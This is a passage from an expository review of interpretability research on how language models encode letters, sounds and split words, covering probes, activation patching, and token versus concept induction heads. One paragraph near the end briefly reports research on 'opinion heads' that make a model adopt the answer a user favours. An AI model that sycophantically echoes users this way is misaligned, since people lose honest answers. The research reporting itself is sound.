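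They then retrained the small model on altered text. One version replaced each vocabulary item with its own fixed random string, which leaves the grammar intact but breaks any link between how a word looks and what it means. Another replaced every letter at random each time. For each version, they trained models with byte-pair encoding tokens and models with whole-word tokens.

| Training text | Byte-pair encoding | Whole words |
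|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random strings | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When the tokens were whole words, the probes found no letter information once spelling and meaning were unrelated. The model must therefore learn some letters from words that share both a string and part of their meaning or grammar, such as "walked" and "jumped". With byte-pair encoding, some letter information remained even when the letters were random, and Sato and Sasano traced it to the tokenizer's merge rules. If the tokenizer gives high priority to joining "b" and "c", a token that ends in "b" will seldom come right before one that starts with "c", so the order of tokens carries some information about their letters. In a further test with random letters and a specially designed tokenizer, accuracy was 62.4%. It fell to 50.1% when Sato and Sasano replaced the tokens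 at random after tokenization, which destroys these patterns.

Random letters left more letter information than fixed random strings did, possibly because the tokenizer has to cut random text in many more places, which gives the merge rules more chances to contribute such information.

### Sounds, and a head that copies them

The evidence on letters comes only from probes, but there is also causal evidence for sounds. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe on the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains. The probe got the sounds right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they replaced the embeddings with random vectors.

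The probe also yields a direction for each sound. McLaughlin and colleagues asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", and changed the embedding $E$ of "leet" to

$$E + c(\mu - \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the direction for its "ee" sound, $\mu$ the direction for the vowel in "let", and $c$ the strength of the change. As they increased $c$, the model tended to switch from rhymes with "ee" to words with the other vowel. Later layers must therefore have used something along these directions.

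To find which components affect the choice of rhyme, the researchers patched activations between prompts that asked for rhymes with different words, such as "clean" and "track". An attention head in layer 12 of 16 had the largest average effect, 0.48 on a scale where 1 means a complete switch to the other answer. The next largest effect was 0.19. At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word to be rhymed and copies information about its sound. So some information about the token's sound remains at its own position through most of the network, in a form that an attention head can use.

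When the researchers ablated this head and two others with nearly identical attention patterns, the model no longer answered with a single rhyming token. For "plush", it might instead produce "l" and then "ush", and its answers did not always rhyme. Leaving any one of the three heads in place was enough to preserve the original behaviour.

Decoded with the logit lens, the first head's output for "plush" includes an Arabic token for the "sh" sound, and its output for "clean" includes a Hindi token pronounced "een". Several languages and scripts can therefore share information about sound rather than meaning. An experiment that counts everything two languages share as concept-level would misclassify this sound information.

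## How pieces of a word are joined into one meaning

Detokenization, the joining of a word's pieces, can only finish at the last piece. In "northeastern", which is split into the tokens "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", only "astern" can receive information from all the other pieces. The same is true of names. Feucht and colleagues point out that "Space" could begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so in "Space Needle" the model can't add facts about Seattle until it has processed "Needle". Sometimes the model can start before the last piece, because a text that contains "The", "_E" and "iff" is almost certainly about the Eiffel Tower.

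### One word, step by step

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this process in Llama-2-7b by splitting words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. For example, they gave the model "poor" as "_po" followed by "or". They then compared the hidden state at "or" with the intact word's hidden state at the same layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At layer 30, the second-to-last layer (numbering starts at zero), the similarity is 0.91 for "poor", so the model joins the pieces well. For "error", split into "_err" and "or", it is only 0.48.

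For "poor", the process runs roughly like this:

1. The position of "or" starts with the embedding of "or", which is the same in every word that ends with this token. Until layer 1, it receives nothing from "_po" that affects the outcome.
2. In layer 1, a few attention heads copy a small signal from the position of "_po" to the position of "or". The signal depends on which token came first.
3. The MLP in layer 1 processes this signal together with what the position already holds about "or". Its output turns the state towards the one for "poor".
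4. After layer 2, the state contains most of what the later layers need to finish the job.

To separate the roles of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built about 12,700 pairs of words, each with one split that works and one that fails. In half the pairs, the words share their last token, like "poor" and "error". The MLP gets the same local input in both, so the difference must come from the first token, through attention. In the other half, the words share their first token, like "folder" and "food" when "fo" is the first token of both. Attention has almost the same information to copy, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last token.

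The researchers patched one component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far this moved the late state towards the successful word, where 100% means as close as the successful run itself gets. When the pair shared its last token, patching the attention output of layer 1 moved the state 53% of the way, and patching any single MLP's output moved it at most 28%. When the pair shared its first token, the same attention patch moved the state only 1%, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 moved it 53%.

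The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact successful word in 27.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% without it and 3.9% with a patch from an unrelated word. Successful splits matched in 60.4% of cases, so the patch transfers a substantial part of the effect, but far from all of it. Layer 1 also moves information between ordinary words, as in "the cat" and "a cat", but the same attention patch had only about an eighth of the effect there.

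### What attention moves

Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 carry most of the signal. Head 27 alone accounts for 17% of the distance and heads 24 and 28 together for 7%, but all three together account for 39%, more than the sum of their separate effects. These heads matter because of the content they copy from the previous token. Patching their attention patterns made almost no difference, probably because the last token attends to the one before it in both runs.

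The signal from "fo" is nearly the same in "folder" and "food", although one split works and the other fails, so its content isn't the finished word. It points slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so the measured similarity is small but unlikely to be noise.

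How a head finds the right earlier piece is easier to see in GPT-2, where Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, read part of the answer from the weights without running the model. The input to GPT-2's first attention layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so they could split each attention score into six terms. One of them depends on how well the two tokens match:

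$$\frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, and the $\sigma$ values come from normalization. In head 7, when the current token is "iens", this term is highest for "_sap" and second highest for "Al" out of 50,257 possible earlier tokens, which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". When the current token is "_Jackson", the earlier tokens with the highest values include "_Peter", "_Jesse" and "_Michael".

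Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head ranks the tokens that precede the current one in web text. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a correct item ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Head 7 scored 0.88 and the lowest head 0.29, which suggests that only some heads specialize in this. Two further terms depend only on position and favour nearby tokens, so "iens" attends to a "_sap" right before it rather than one from the previous page.

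The weights of one layer in a 12-layer model can't show what happens in later layers, or how the model avoids joining a complete word to its neighbours. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that Llama-2-7b treats split words and single-token words differently. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then this attention fell by up to 90%. Single-token words attended less to the preceding token at first and more in later layers.

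### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter also split single-token words into as many as six pieces and patched the whole state at the last piece. With two pieces, patching the state after layer 2 was enough to move the outcome 80% of the way. With six pieces, the same shift required the state after layer 6. Most of the extra depth came from the third piece, which added about three layers, while each further piece added less than one.

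In longer words, the middle tokens pass information from the first token toward the last. To test this, the researchers replaced the state at a middle position in a successful run with the state from a failed run. The token at that position is the same in both runs, so any damage must come from what the position had picked up from the first token. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window shifted about one layer deeper with each successive position. Replacing all the middle states at once lowered the similarity to the intact word by up to 21%, compared with 9% in three-token words. This drop was larger than the sum of the drops from replacing each state separately, so the positions can partly compensate for each other. Much of the similarity remained, which suggests that the last token also receives information directly from the first.

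The same division between attention and MLP appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families. The number of layers varied with positional encoding, which is how a model represents word order. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each position. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama uses, rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

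| Positional encoding | Models | Layer at which two-token words reach 80% | Four-token words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama-2-7b, Gemma-2-2B | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions | two OPT models, GPT-Neo, GPT-2 Large and XL | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter suspect that a head with direct access to distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first compute the distance. They haven't tested this. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because Pythia-1B needs 3 layers and the similarly sized OPT-1.3B needs 7. But these existing models also differ in other ways, so a firm conclusion would require training the same model with each encoding.

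In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the whole state after layer 1 moves the outcome by only 2.3%. If the smaller GPT-2 that Kamoda and colleagues studied works similarly, its first layer begins to attend to the right pieces, but most of the joining happens later, so the first layer's weights can explain only part of the process.

### When joining fails

Whether the model joins the pieces of a word into one meaning can depend on where the word is split. When "advanced" is split into "_ad" and "vanced", the model makes almost the same predictions as it does for the intact word. After "_advance" and "d", it instead predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

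Busigin and Pinter could often detect as early as layer 2 whether a word's pieces were joined successfully. They took the 20% of splits most similar to the intact word and the 20% least similar, and used the difference between the two groups' average states as a direction. Projecting a new state onto this direction predicted success with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. A probe built the same way from words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction from isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91.

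Leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier than it would be in practice. All splits of a word are in the same set, either training or test, but different words can end in the same token. The probe may therefore rely partly on endings that tend to fail, such as a lone "d".

A larger limitation is that the method needs an intact token for comparison, so it can't cover words like "northeastern", which are the ones models have to join in ordinary text. The model has also seen "poor" as a single token many times in training, so it may handle an unusual split of "poor" differently from a word it has only seen in pieces.

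### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues studied words and names that the tokenizer normally splits into several tokens. They applied their probes for current and nearby tokens to 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". At the last token of the subject's name, the probes' accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. It didn't drop like this at other tokens, including the earlier tokens of the same names. The same pattern appeared at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and also in Llama-3-8b.

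They call this erasure and take it as a footprint of joining. If so, it should be possible to find the units a model joins by looking for places where it occurs. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, their erasure score amounts to

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

Each $D$ is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token at its own position. The other two terms use probes at every position in the sequence to predict each of the two preceding tokens. $D_{\text{inside}}$ is the sum of the drops for tokens in the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ is the sum for tokens before it. Dividing by $2n+1$, the number of drops, makes sequences of different lengths comparable. In "Calgary", with the tokens "_Cal", "g" and "ary", the loss of "_Cal" at the position of "g"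 raises the score of the whole name but lowers the score of the sequence "g", "ary", which helps to find where the word begins.

An algorithm then divides each document into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or names, although others, such as "gold medalists", may well be units for the model. On a more varied collection of text, the ten highest-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b included both "excursion" and a row of 72 equals signs. The score is therefore good evidence that erasure tends to coincide with the ends of words, but it isn't a reliable way to list a model's vocabulary.

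"Erasure" may also be too strong a word, since a drop in probe accuracy doesn't mean that the information is gone.

### Reading the whole word from one state

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the whole word can be identified from the last token's state. They split single-token words at random into two to five pieces, then looked for the vocabulary item whose input embedding was most similar to that state. This is a version of the logit lens for the current word rather than the next. In Llama-2-7b, it identified the original word more than 80% of the time at layer 15. When a typo caused the split, it found the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

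Words that the tokenizer always splits into several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes. They asked the model in a new prompt to repeat a word, but put the last token's state where the word would be. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed whichever layer the state came from. The researchers suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it recognizes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. But the prompt could also cause these failures, since the model never receives such vectors as input during training.

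The model can write out the word, producing its original pieces in the right order, from the same layers where the probes of Feucht and colleagues stop finding those pieces. The spelling is therefore probably still available there in a form that the probes don't detect. The model may have replaced the separate pieces with something closer to an entry for the word, from which later layers can recover the spelling.

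Kaplan and colleagues believe that the MLPs retrieve this entry from memory. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the embedding of "eating". About 5% of the outputs matched. When the researchers removed these outputs, the share of words they could read from the state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number at random had little effect.

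Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup. When they scaled the output of layer 1's MLP from zero to its normal strength, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no threshold. This isn't strong evidence against a lookup, because the scaling happens after the MLP has computed its output. Even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector, adding half of that vector would have about half the effect.

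The two groups also seem to disagree about timing because they measure different things. One finds that joining is mostly done by layer 2, and the other finds that the word is readable only from layer 5 or later. Patching shows when the state contains enough for later layers to finish the word, whereas the logit lens and Patchscopes can detect the word only once it is in a form that matches an input embedding or works in place of one.

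### A meaning or a list of pieces

When a word is split into pieces, such as "poor" into "_po" and "or", the last token's state can become very similar to the state for the intact word. In the fifth of splits that work best, the average similarity is 0.97, and the top prediction is the same 78% of the time. If the last token's state held only a list of pieces, the two states should stay different, since the intact word never had those pieces. The joined state also contains more than an average of the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues turned joined states into new single-token vocabulary items for Llama-2-7b, with a short training run to adjust the new vectors. On one Wikipedia dataset, the model's accuracy was 51.9%, close to the original 52.2%. When they built the new items from the average embedding of each word's pieces, accuracy fell to 47.3%.

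Kaplan and colleagues also made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, and compared each last-token state with the most similar states from other words and nonwords. This comparison distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. But a model could recognize words without representing their meanings.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) come closer to testing meaning in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Their method, Concept Lens, produces a vector for a phrase such as "black hole" by asking a model to remember the phrase and then giving it an unrelated sentence about Paris. It subtracts what the model's states over that sentence normally contain and averages the results. The researchers can then compare this vector with a hidden state from another prompt. They split 500 words like "airport" into two tokens each. In five models, the vector matched the correct intact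 word 98.0–99.8% of the time, while the average of the two pieces' own vectors matched it at most 66.8% of the time.

The prompts in the main tests describe a concept without naming it. One is a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent the concept of a black hole first. Neither "black" nor "hole" appears in the prompt, so any match with the vector for "black hole" can't come from tokens in the prompt.

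The match could still come from tokens the model is about to write, and a match on "black" alone would fit "black coffee" just as well. Gong and colleagues therefore used 37 pairs of concepts that share their first token. They counted a pair as correct only if each prompt's state matched its own concept better than the other one. Qwen3.6-27B got 26 pairs right and Llama-3.3-70B got 25, while the first token alone can't distinguish any of them. But averaging the pieces' vectors also gave the right answer for 14 of Qwen's 26 pairs and 17 of Llama's 25. More than half of the successes therefore require only an unordered list of pieces. A stricter control would keep all the tokens the same and change the meaning, for example by comparing "cardinals" in a text about birds with "cardinals" in a report from the Vatican.

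Their interventions are harder to explain with a list. In 2,400 trials per model, they removed one concept's vector from the hidden states and added another's. In 16–59% of trials, depending on the model, the new concept's answer entered the model's top ten predictions and the original answer dropped out. When they only added the new vector, this happened in 7–55% of trials, compared with less than 2% for a random vector. The answers are facts about the concept rather than parts of its name, so later layers must have used the vector to find them. However, the vectors come from positions after the phrase, so they don't show what the phrase's own last token holds.

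In an experiment on the last token, Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into two tokens and asked Llama-2-7b for the capitals. It got 88% right, compared with 95% for intact names. Removing the few MLP outputs that matched the country's name reduced its accuracy on the split names to 41%, while removing the same number at random reduced it to 74%. The model therefore relies on the joined word to recall a fact about the country. But the researchers chose these outputs by how well they matched the name's embedding, which may carry the name's spelling as well as its meaning.

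## Two kinds of attention head that copy text

If the last token of a word holds something like an entry for the whole word, an attention head that reads this position could copy the word in one step. A token induction head instead copies a word like "waxwing" one token at a time, first "w", then "ax", then "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model*, Feucht and colleagues searched four language models for both kinds of head. The title comes from dual-route models of reading in psychology, which hold that people can either sound out a word or recognize it as a whole.

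### Finding heads that carry a whole word

The search uses pairs of prompts made mostly of random tokens. For "waxwing", a pair could look like this:

| Prompt | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | fix, any, bar, w, ax, wing | fix, any, bar, w |
| Corrupted | there, comes, like, object, the, points | fix, any, bar, w |

A newline separates the halves. The model has to predict what follows the final "w". In the clean prompt, it can copy "ax" from the first half. In the corrupted prompt, new random tokens have replaced the first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers then test one head at a time:

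1. They run the clean prompt and save the head's output at the second "bar".
2. They run the corrupted prompt and replace the same head's output at "bar" with the saved one.
3. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" at the next position, where the model has just read "w".

The average rise is the concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $l$:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \big[ P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2) \big]$$

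$C$ is a set of 1,024 multi-token names and phrases, and $c_2$ is the second token of each. The names and phrases are subjects taken from a collection of factual statements, such as "Paul Chambers" from "Paul Chambers plays bass".

To find heads that copy single tokens, they put a sequence of random tokens $r$ from a set $R$ in place of the name and measure the probability of its first token, directly at "bar":

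$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \big[ P_{\text{patched}}(r_1) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_1) \big]$$

After "bar", "w" is the next token and "ax" is the next-next token. Either kind of head could raise the probability of "w", because copying a whole word also copies its first token. When the model predicts "ax", both prompts already include "w", so a head that copied only "w" would contribute little to the prediction. Feucht and colleagues therefore reason that a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably copies the whole word. A general signal to repeat earlier text would not be enough to produce "ax", because the corrupted prompt contains no earlier "ax" to repeat.

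The head could still be copying a list of upcoming tokens without treating them as a word. To check, the researchers also measured how much each head raises the probability of the second token in a random sequence. In all four models, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. They call this preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

The comparison has a weakness, because the same proportional increase in a token's odds raises its probability more when the token was already fairly likely. If a head triples a token's odds, the token's probability rises by about 2 percentage points if it started at 1%, but by only 0.002 points if it started at 0.001%. "Chambers" is presumably much more likely after "Paul" than one random token is after another, so a head that copies lists could also score higher on names. Comparing changes in log-odds would largely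 remove this difference.

The concept copying score also cannot distinguish a word's meaning from its whole spelling. A head that carried "waxwing" as a string, with no information about birds, could score just as well. The evidence that these heads carry meaning comes from experiments that remove them or transplant their outputs between translation prompts.

### Locations and overlap

In all four models, heads with high concept copying scores cluster in the early-middle layers. In OLMo-2-7b, for example, the top four concept induction heads are in layers 10 (two heads), 15 and 17. Heads with high token copying scores are more scattered and more often in late layers. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) also reports token copying fairly late. Of the 1,024 heads it surveyed, the 40 whose attention best predicted the next token all did so by copying what followed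 an earlier occurrence of the current token, and 37 of them were in layers 15–22 or 25–31.

Some of the difference in location comes from how the scores are calculated. The concept copying score patches a head at "bar" but measures the effect one position later. The head's output can reach that position only if an attention head in a later layer carries it there. A head in the last layer therefore always scores zero, and a head near the end is less likely to score high because few later heads can carry its output. The token copying score doesn't have this restriction, because a late head can directly affect the prediction at its own position.

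The two scores also select mostly different heads:

| Model | Training tokens | Correlation between the scores | Overlap among the top heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | Negative | Lower |
| Llama-3-8b | Over 15 trillion | None | Lower |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Negative | Higher |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Negative | Higher |

In every model, a few heads rank in the top 64 for both concept copying and token copying. This overlap alone doesn't suggest a connection, since two unrelated rankings of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads would share about four of their top 64 by chance. Feucht and colleagues conclude that concept copying and token copying are separate roles. The lack of a positive correlation between the two scores supports this, although the concept copying score is biased against late heads, which may have contributed to the negative correlations.

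### Where the heads attend

A token induction head attends to the token it is about to copy. A head that copies a whole word should instead attend to the word's last token, where the model has joined the pieces. Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated phrase ending in "the windowpane". The tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When Llama-2-7b reaches the second "the", the top token-copying heads attend to "window", and the top concept-copying heads attend to "ane".

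To measure this across all heads, the researchers defined two matching scores:

$$\text{NextTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} A^{(l,h)}[x'_n, r_1]$$

$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} A^{(l,h)}[x'_n, c_m]$$

Here $x'_n$ is the last random token before the copy would begin, such as the second "bar", and $A$ is the attention from there to an earlier token. The next-token score uses the first token of a random sequence, $r_1$. The last-token score uses the final token of a name, $c_m$, with equal numbers of names that are two, three, four and five tokens long. Both scores multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, then rescale the results to sum to one. Heads that are inactive on a given text often attend to its start, where the value vector tends to be short, so the weighting reduces the influence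 of this attention.

In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlate with next-token matching scores at 0.63, and concept copying scores correlate with last-token matching scores at 0.44. Both correlations are also significant in the other three models. Matching scores depend on attention and copying scores depend on changes in the prediction, so the correlations between them support the distinction. But last-token matching accounts for only about 19% of the variation in concept copying scores, compared with about 40% for next-token matching and token copying. Last-token matching scores are also lower overall. Feucht and colleagues suggest this may be because attention can spread over a word's tokens, since the model may already recognize "windowpane" at "p".

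### Heads that do both

Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b (head 2 in layer 11) has the third-highest token copying score, but it also attends strongly to the last tokens of names. In the "windowpane" example, it attends to "ane". Some heads with high concept copying scores, including head 13.23, also attend to the next token, with next-token matching scores of up to 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a whole word. When a word is a single token, the next token is also the last token.

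Some heads also change roles during training. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b have public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, so the researchers could compute the scores at different stages. Some of OLMo-2-7b's top concept induction heads first had high token copying scores, which suggests that a head can start by copying single tokens and later copy whole words, perhaps once earlier layers have learned to combine the tokens of a word. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

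Feucht and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of copying remain partly fused in Pythia because it had much less training. Pythia's higher overlap fits this idea, but the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2-7b also has a higher overlap than Llama-2-7b despite training on twice as many tokens.

### How much one head contributes

Single heads have very small effects. In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 has the highest concept copying score, 0.0011, which means that patching it raises the probability of the second token by an average of 0.11 percentage points. The next-highest score is about a tenth of that. Head 14.1 also ranks first, by a wide margin, as a function vector head (one whose output signals which task the model should perform), so the clearest example of a concept induction head may have more than one role.

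A head can be important even if patching it has a small effect. Patching one head leaves the other 1,023 still responding to the corrupted prompt at "bar", where they have nothing to copy. A later head must also pass the information on to the next position. And if a model normally spreads copying over many heads, restoring one will have little effect.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of such spreading. It compares ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters to models that have a dedicated copying head, and counts the induction heads in each, meaning heads that strongly attend to the right token in a repeated random sequence. At one sequence length, the ordinary models had 13–15 induction heads and the models with a dedicated copying head had 4. The models with fewer induction heads also copied better, so the number of these heads is not a reliable measure of how well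 a model copies.

A high attention score likewise doesn't guarantee a large effect. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small models had a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Replacing that head's output with zeros clearly reduced copying in OPT-125m and Pythia-160m, but had a weak or non-significant effect on it in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70m, ablating the MLP in the same layer did more damage than ablating the head.

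The small scores make the ranking of concept induction heads less certain. In Llama-2-7b, every head ranked below head 14.1 scores around 0.0001 or lower, so tiny differences determine which heads rank in the top 32 or 80. Feucht and colleagues therefore also ablate and patch whole groups of heads, which better tests whether the top-ranked heads copy concepts.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Researchers use "induction head" in two senses. In the mechanistic sense, it is a head in the circuit that Elhage and colleagues traced. In the behavioural sense, it is any head that passes Olsson and colleagues' test on repeated random tokens.

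The mechanism is easiest to study in very small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains a transformer to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels. The model has two attention layers, with one head in each, and no MLPs.

In a model with 32 layers, a head can show the same behaviour for other reasons. It could match the last two or three tokens instead of one, or combine information from many earlier heads. A high score on random tokens is also weak evidence of what the head does in ordinary text. Random sequences contain almost no grammar or meaning, so repetition is one of the few patterns a head can respond to. A head that normally does something more complicated may copy in this setting, and one that copies from meaningful text may do nothing.

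*France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) examines how context affects copying. In one example, the model reads that Mary plans to study philosophy in either France or Spain, or else join a mathematics programme in Germany or France. It then has to complete "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or". Larger models usually repeat "France", which makes sense because the second mention refers to the mathematics programme. After a plain list that mentions France twice, they generally avoid repeating it. The induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified also attend to earlier words differently depending on this context. All the names were single tokens, so the difference can't come from how the tokenizer splits words.

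Heads outside the usual definition can also carry information from earlier in the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied "opinion heads", which affect whether a model adopts an answer that the user favours. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of the 1,024 heads met the thresholds for both attention and copying on random tokens, and none of the top ten opinion heads was among them. The opinion heads still affected the model's answer when the user described the favoured answer without using any of its tokens.

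The definition of a concept induction head is behavioural as well. Feucht and colleagues show where these heads attend and what effect they have, but they don't trace how the heads find the right word. The standard induction circuit can't fully explain how they do this. When the model reaches the second "the", a token induction head can find "window" because that position has a record of the token just before it. At the end of the word, the token just before "ane" is "p", and "the" is three positions back. Some earlier component would have to bring a record of "the" to "ane", or the head would have to find the word in another way, such as by the meaning of the surrounding text. Random prompts have little such meaning, so the heads must have at least one method that works without it.

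### Heads that retrieve without literal copying

Another way to look for heads that carry more than exact tokens is to measure how much each head's output contributes to the correct answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) does this for retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long text. The usual method counts how often a head attends most strongly to the same token that the model then generates. With the paper's method, LOCOS, a head's score also rises when it attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of a different word, "Yuki".

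They test it on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a short factual statement, called the needle, in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The question uses different words from the needle, so the model has to find it by meaning. For an answer token $y$, the contribution of a head from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\, u_y^\top W_O W_V x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from the current position $i$ to position $j$, $W_O W_V x_j$ is what the OV matrix extracts from the state there, and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. A head that gives a position 30% of its attention contributes nothing if its output is perpendicular to $u_y$. With only 8% of its attention on that position, another head can contribute a lot.

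LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the text:

$$S = \left\langle \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j \right\rangle$$

The needle has $n$ tokens, the whole text has $N$, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all correct answer tokens. In an illustrative example by Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the difference is about 4.5. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of heads that raise the answer's logit equally from all parts of the text.

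To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's queries with an average query. This makes the head's attention nearly independent of the content, while its OV matrix stays the same. They measured answer quality with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the generated and correct answers from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the results for 50 heads were:

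| How the heads were selected | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same comparison using attention only | 0.148 |
| Literal copying, scored on a literal retrieval test | 0.292 |
| Literal copying, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating up to 50 random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Across six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to nearly zero in five and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed near their original levels.

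Since LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, removing them might lower that logit without affecting retrieval. To test this, Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that contribute to the answer mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to the original level, so the source of a head's contribution matters. Measuring what a head writes was not always better than measuring attention alone. The two methods performed similarly in two models, and attention did better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads chosen by attention reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

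Ablating the selected heads also damaged literal retrieval in five of the six models, though more slowly than non-literal retrieval, so the heads aren't purely non-literal. The benchmark may explain part of this. A model can learn that the answer is "Yuki" only from the text, so even after it finds the right statement by meaning, some head may have to copy the name. LOCOS can credit that head as well as one that connects the question with the Eiffel Tower.

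It's unclear whether LOCOS heads are the same as concept induction heads. Gema and colleagues don't compare them, and the two research groups studied different models. Their locations suggest that they differ, since the ten groups of heads with the highest LOCOS scores in Qwen3-8B are in layers 29–34 of 36, whereas concept induction heads are usually in early-middle layers. But the concept copying score is biased against late heads, while LOCOS favours them because it multiplies a head's output directly by the unembedding, without accounting for what later layers do with it. Concept induction heads might bring the meaning of a word to the current position, and LOCOS heads might turn it into an answer several layers later.

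Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching on the same retrieval task. Both methods placed the top ten heads mainly in late layers, so the late location isn't just an artefact of LOCOS. But the methods agreed on only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Because two methods can disagree this much on a single task, a low overlap between LOCOS heads and concept induction heads would not show that the two groups do different jobs. A better test would be to find both groups in one model, ablate each, and compare the damage to non-literal retrieval and word translation.

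## What changes when one kind of head is removed or transplanted

In 1966, the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a man who, after a brain injury, read the word CANARY aloud as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still reach the meaning of a word, but not its letters or its sound, a condition called deep dyslexia. People with surface dyslexia, which Marshall and Newcombe described in 1973, have the opposite problem and can't read a word without first sounding it out. Psychologists call such a pair a double dissociation, because each kind of damage spares what the other impairs.

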